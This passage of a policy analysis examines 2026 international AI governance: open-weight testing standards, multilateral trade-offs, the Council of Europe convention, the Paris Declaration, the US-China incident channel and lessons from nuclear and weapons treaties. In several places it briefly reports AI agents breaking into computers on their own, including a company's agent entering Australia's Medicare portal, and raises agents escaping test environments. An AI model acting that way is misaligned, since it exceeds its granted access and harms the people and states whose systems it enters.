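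A ban on publishing the weights of any advanced model would cover more of the danger, but it would take away the models that let Singapore, and potentially Rwanda, avoid relying on a foreign company's servers. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that American officials are already considering restrictions on open models. Since Chinese companies publish several of the best ones, an international ban would depend on Beijing's cooperation. A narrower standard would let companies publish any model that outside testers find unable to give substantial help with a biological weapon, even after attempts to remove its safeguards. Countries without AI developers could accept this standard more readily, and their own institutes could repeat the test on every published model.

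## Where multilateral compromise breaks down

A common test for open models would bind only the states that accept it, and the states whose companies release the best models are among the hardest to persuade. Negotiators can usually win over reluctant governments by asking for less, or they can keep the stricter test and go ahead with fewer members.

### Breadth and depth

Academics usually define multilateral cooperation as three or more states coordinating their conduct under general principles. Natorski (2025) applies this definition to AI in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and describes a paradox in which governments, companies and international bodies have written hundreds of frameworks, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. Those states have mostly made soft-law commitments.

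In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that such commitments can look more successful than they are, because governments often comply with treaties they have written to require little of them. They were replying to the Chayeses, whose theory of good standing came up earlier, and who had taken states' generally good compliance with treaties as evidence that persuasion works better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a 1998 article they argued that a group which starts with the most willing states and admits others later will end up with deeper cooperation than one that starts with everybody.

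Suppose ten states are negotiating how long a company must hold back a new frontier model while outsiders test it. One hosts 75% of frontier development and will accept seven days. Another hosts 15% and will accept 14. The other eight together host 10% and would accept 60. These shares are close to the present distribution of AI computing capacity.

| Agreement | Testing period | Share of frontier models covered | Average over all frontier models |
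|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, under one rule | 7 days | 100% | 7 days |
| Nine, without the largest | 14 days | 25% | 3.5 days |
| The eight most willing | 60 days | 10% | 6 days |
| All ten, each at its own limit | 7, 14 or 60 days | 100% | 13.4 days |

When all members must follow a single rule, the least willing member determines how strict it is. The broad agreement has the best average of the first three, but which agreement is better depends on how long testing takes. If testers need 30 days to find a dangerous ability, seven days are nearly useless however many models the rule covers, and only the eight-state agreement would find anything. If the test takes an afternoon, the broad agreement is clearly better.

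The last row follows a 2004 argument by the political scientist Michael Gilligan. He showed that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises when all members must adopt the same policy, and that it can disappear if each may commit to a different level. The 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations works a little like this, since each country chooses which regulations to apply. Varying commitments would be harder for AI testing, because the eight willing states might not make their own companies wait 60 days while foreign competitors waited seven. Different levels suit duties that put companies at little competitive disadvantage, such as reporting incidents.

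### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars regard it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention is a compromise between American negotiators, who wanted to confine the duties to public bodies, and the European Commission, which wanted them to cover companies as well. Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks but may choose how. It declares whether it will apply the convention's own duties to them or take "other appropriate measures".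 The duties would therefore apply in full to a triage model used by a public hospital, while the state could rely on its existing consumer law if a private clinic used the same model.

The convention also has large exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law. It excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet in use.

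These concessions helped win signatures from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan as well as the EU. But by September 2026 the convention had not entered into force, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and only the EU had deposited one. The EU's AI Act already regulates companies in more detail than the convention does, so ratifying required little change from the EU, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted. The EU signed for its 27 members, which have not signed separately, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

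Even before ratifying, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not ratify. Portfolio describes an analysis by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for regulating AI on human rights grounds. Some governments may also hesitate because entry into force would set up a conference of the parties, which would interpret the text and gradually develop common expectations. This would delegate only a little authority, but Abbott and Snidal thought the consequences of this kind of delegation were the hardest to judge in advance.

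Two years is not a long wait for a treaty to take effect. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened in November 2001, took effect in July 2004 and now has around 80 parties. The AI convention may also take effect and gain many parties, but so far its drafters have given up a uniform rule for companies without getting a treaty in force.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

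Declarations need no ratification, so governments can produce them much faster. Two appeared seven weeks apart in the autumn of 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland published the first, a September appeal on frontier models. Both companies and governments signed the second, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has posted on Government.nl.

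| | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Training and internal use | Not covered | Developers can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
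| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Companies and governments align how they classify incidents and share timely information, including on warning signs |
| International body | UN members explore an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | Signatories explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reporting |
| Help for countries without developers | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Comparable test results in a public repository |
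| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nine countries |
| Companies | None | Nine |
| Legal force | None | None |

The signatories in Paris often used the word "commit", but they set no deadlines and appointed nobody to judge whether they had kept their promises. Their firmest phrase, "strict compliance", refers to standards that national authorities set or recognise, which companies usually have to obey anyway.

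Some of the Paris text is more useful than the September appeal. The governments recognised that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Clearer liability would matter to a country in the position Australia was in after an American company's agent got into its Medicare portal. The developers' promise about shutdown covers unreleased models, which most other rules do not. However, it applies only to operations "within their control", so it does not help once someone has downloaded a model's weights. For downloaded models, the developers only acknowledged the risk that users will remove safeguards.

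Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain signed only the Paris text, and three of those four are on The Jakarta Post's list of notable absentees from the September appeal. Fifteen countries that had backed the appeal, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, were not on the Paris list, nor was the European Commission. They may simply not have been at the meeting. The United States, China and India signed neither text.

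The Paris group's testing duties were weaker than the September group's, even though it had less than half as many governments and smaller groups can usually agree on firmer duties. The most likely explanation is that the parties now included the companies that would have to submit to the tests. An agreement can go only as far as its least willing participant will accept, and a small group can include a very reluctant one.

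The companies' signatures still add something that governments could not supply, since President Macron, for example, cannot promise how OpenAI will behave in California. Three large American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed even though their own government stayed out. A company's public promise may have more legal effect than a president's, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers. The other signatories were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer were missing, which gives those who signed a reason to interpret "where appropriate" loosely. A signatory could also drop the promise when its chief executive changes, and a government order would override it, as in June. The declaration's dependence on "competent national authorities" fits Natorski's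 conclusion from earlier AI diplomacy that states still make the decisions even where companies appear to take part as equals.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

While other governments were collecting signatures, the United States and China negotiated with each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The visit led to agreements on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents.

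*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". Neither text defines an incident, and *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is equally brief.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

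The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, but it is unclear whether officials met that day. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November, so both governments can claim that an exchange took place in November even if the officials did not meet.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed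 humans should always be involved in military decisions.

That last agreement goes well beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear launches. But unlike the Lima sentence, it does not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The word "involved" is also as vague as "human control" in the Lima sentence.

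The two governments also continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a summit that was personally very warm but produced no major breakthrough.

### Should two powers settle it between them?

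The main argument for an agreement between only the United States and China is that it could cover nearly all frontier AI training without any other country's consent. Two governments can also agree on specific, practical terms that 128 countries would probably struggle to draft. In 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships in simulated attacks, and to meet every year to discuss complaints.

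An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be particularly useful after a year in which AI agents have broken into computers on their own. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A phone call might be enough, but if an American company's agent got into a Chinese power grid today, US officials would have no agreed contact to call.

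A channel for AI incidents does little good if nobody knows when to use it. The Tribune compares it with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Nobody has settled what counts as an AI incident, which could be a stolen model, an agent that escapes its test environment or a sudden market crash. Officials also have to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and he declined, although the two defence ministries had shared a hotline since 2008.

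The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times. But Trump has two years left in office, and an incident channel is most useful when leaders do not get on.

Other countries have more reason to object to a channel between Washington and Beijing. When an American agent opened Australian files, such a channel would not have alerted Canberra. A column in The Tribune warns that stability talks between the two powers could become an attempt to write everyone else's rules. It advises India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers do so alone. It adds that their competition for markets limits how far they can collude and gives countries like India some leverage.

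The objection would be weaker if a two-power deal came first and other countries could then change it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began roughly this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts. Countries without nuclear weapons then demanded amendments. Mexico pressed for firmer duties on sharing peaceful technology and on disarmament, and the final text included versions of both. The two powers needed these countries' signatures because the treaty was meant to stop them from building bombs. Washington and Beijing need Kenya's consent much less for a rule about their own laboratories, so Kenya would have less power to change it.

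A deep agreement between the two powers does not look close. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead, but Chan calls any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, the channel's likely benefit is a lower risk of misunderstanding, which justifies it even if nothing else follows.

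### What cyber norms and autonomous weapons show

Governments have been trying to agree on rules for cyber operations for longer than on rules for AI. The UN convened its first group of government experts on the subject in 2004. A later group agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, the next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war, and the General Assembly then ran two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021, and a permanent UN body has since taken over, but the norms are still voluntary.

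Russian and American experts both agreed to the 2015 norms. Five months later, in December, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. The norms did not prevent the attack, but they gave other governments an agreed standard to cite when they complained. In 2020 the EU imposed sanctions on the Russian unit it held responsible, though it might have done so without the norms.

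The defence and technology adviser who wrote the column concludes that norms without enforcement still matter because they build habits of consultation, and that any AI regime must include China. He also thinks a process this slow can't keep up with AI. The cyber norms would also fit the AI incidents of 2026 badly, because they cover what governments do or knowingly allow, and there is no sign that Washington knew an OpenAI agent was opening Australian files.

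Talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention have produced even less. They began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly inhumane arms and last banned a new type of weapon, the blinding laser, in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would have about a 28% chance of facing no objections. Real objections are not random, but the consensus rule makes the most determined opponent very powerful.

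In November 2026 the convention's review conference considered whether to start negotiating a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted negotiations to finish within a year, and about 100 states supported binding rules. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for a treaty, a result Ziegler (2026) calls minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian objections. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, also names the United States and Israel as opponents.

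The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, which may or may not be binding. This goes slightly further than their 2023 mandate, which required only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but accepted that others might find it disappointing. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. The opponents have made no concessions in twelve years of talks, and the weapons are already in use in Ukraine.

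The weapons talks had a clearer subject than the cyber talks and more support for a binding rule, but they did worse because the states that would have to give something up could block the result. States accepted the cyber norms because they were voluntary. A proposal to limit AI training would face the same difficulty as the weapons talks, since the main objectors would be the countries that do most of the training.

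### What states without frontier developers ask in return

Even if the great powers agree, negotiators still have to persuade other countries. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. She told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that some developing countries had resisted its language on AI safety. They suspected another non-proliferation treaty and asked, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" She sees more agreement on safety now, but that suspicion explains why the leaders who signed the September appeal promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access". The column in The Indian Express argues that India should accept oversight only if it gets fair access to computing power and models.

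Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the original version of this bargain. It recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", with special regard for developing countries.

Developing countries' complaints about delivery are fairly specific:

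- In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive equipment, including to treaty members.
- In 2008 the same group exempted India from its main restriction. A state that had refused the treaty's duties got reactors and fuel, while members in good standing still faced controls.
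- The International Atomic Energy Agency pays for most of its inspections from members' compulsory dues, but its technical assistance relies mainly on voluntary contributions.

Exporters have a serious reason to restrict sales of nuclear equipment, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Iran has long cited Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in defence of its enrichment programme. The article doesn't specify which equipment members must share, so an exporter can refuse almost any sale without clearly breaking it.

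Compromise is also difficult on access to AI. Paying for clinics in a poorer country to use a hosted model keeps the weights with the supplier but leaves the clinics dependent on it. Open weights would avoid that dependence, but nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. The public repositories of test results that the Paris signatories propose carry less risk. They would help a ministry choose a model but would not help it pay for one.

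A better Article IV for AI would specify amounts. For example, it could promise each member without a frontier developer a fixed amount of computing time every year, paid for from the same compulsory budget as the inspections. It could also let members suspend some of their own duties if the supply stopped. Rich governments will resist this because a vague promise is cheaper, but whether they accept it will show whether they are offering an exchange.

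### Ways round a deadlock

States that cannot get everyone to agree can go ahead without the objectors. After talks in the weapons convention failed to ban antipersonnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. States can also take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The seven countries that pushed for a treaty on autonomous weapons could try either approach.

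The mine ban treaty shows what an agreement among willing states can achieve and how it can fail. Most of the world's states joined, and the trade in mines almost disappeared. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026 because Russia had never accepted the ban and was using mines in Ukraine. Such agreements are fragile when members fear a state outside them. An AI agreement that made its members' armies or companies weaker than an outsider's would face the same pressure, while one that only required them to share incident reports would not.

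Britain hopes to build a coalition of its own through the G20, the group of large economies, whose presidency it takes over from the United States in December 2026. The Greek news site enikos.gr summarises a Politico investigation of the plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "pact" on AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He gave Parliament four principles:

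- human control of AI;
- transparency about what laboratories discover;
- independent verification of how developers manage risk;
- making the most of the technology's benefits.

Officials have described a plan in two steps, beginning with standards that AI companies could largely police themselves and leaving formal regulation until later.

One official told Politico that Britain needs something close to a "coalition of the willing". The G20 is an odd place to build one, since it includes the United States, China, Russia and India and its leaders decide by consensus. Politico's sources expect the United States, China or both to resist the second step. A Labour MP said that neither government knew what Britain wanted. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, yet the plan ends then. The first step has a better chance. Britain has a respected testing institute.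 Gordon Brown's G20 summit in London in 2009 also set up the Financial Stability Board, though AI companies, unlike banks, do not need foreign licences.

The UN has the opposite problem, because it includes every country but has very little authority. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence, and its Global Dialogue gives governments a yearly meeting to discuss it. The panel has been willing to speak plainly, saying that the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune. Neither body threatens any country's sovereignty, despite American objections of principle, and their practical value is in defining terms. A country outside the channel between Washington and Beijing can still argue in the Dialogue over what counts as an incident, and the panel can publish an answer. The two powers would find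 that answer awkward to ignore, but they could still do so, and the Dialogue meets too rarely to respond to a fast-moving accident.

Some people expect governments to act only after a disaster, and there is good evidence that disasters speed up agreement. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted conventions on early notification of nuclear accidents and on emergency assistance. The notification convention took effect a month later. The negotiators could build on guidelines that agency experts had published on both subjects in the two years before the accident. Even then, the nuclear powers left reports of accidents involving weapons voluntary.

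The Covid-19 pandemic was a far greater disaster but led to a much slower agreement. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began and without the United States. They left the most disputed part for an annex that they would negotiate later. It was another access bargain, over how countries that share samples of a new virus will get the vaccines made from it.

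The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar but smaller effect. Within ten weeks of the Hugging Face attack, 20 countries had signed the September appeal and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, though these responses were all voluntary or undefined. One of Politico's sources said a large cyberattack on Britain's benefits ministry convinced Burnham that the matter was serious.

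Relying on a worse accident to produce a stronger treaty is risky, because people would be hurt first and the treaty might still be bad. Frightened governments could grant an inspectorate powers they would otherwise refuse, or blame a rival and stop talking to it. A single escaped system might also do damage that no later agreement could repair. States can prepare for a crisis without counting on one, as the nuclear agency's experts did. Officials from a few willing countries could write a three-day notification treaty now, with a definition of an incident, a list of contacts and an annual exercise. If Washington and Beijing later wanted such a treaty quickly, they would be more likely to start from a text that other countries had already tried.
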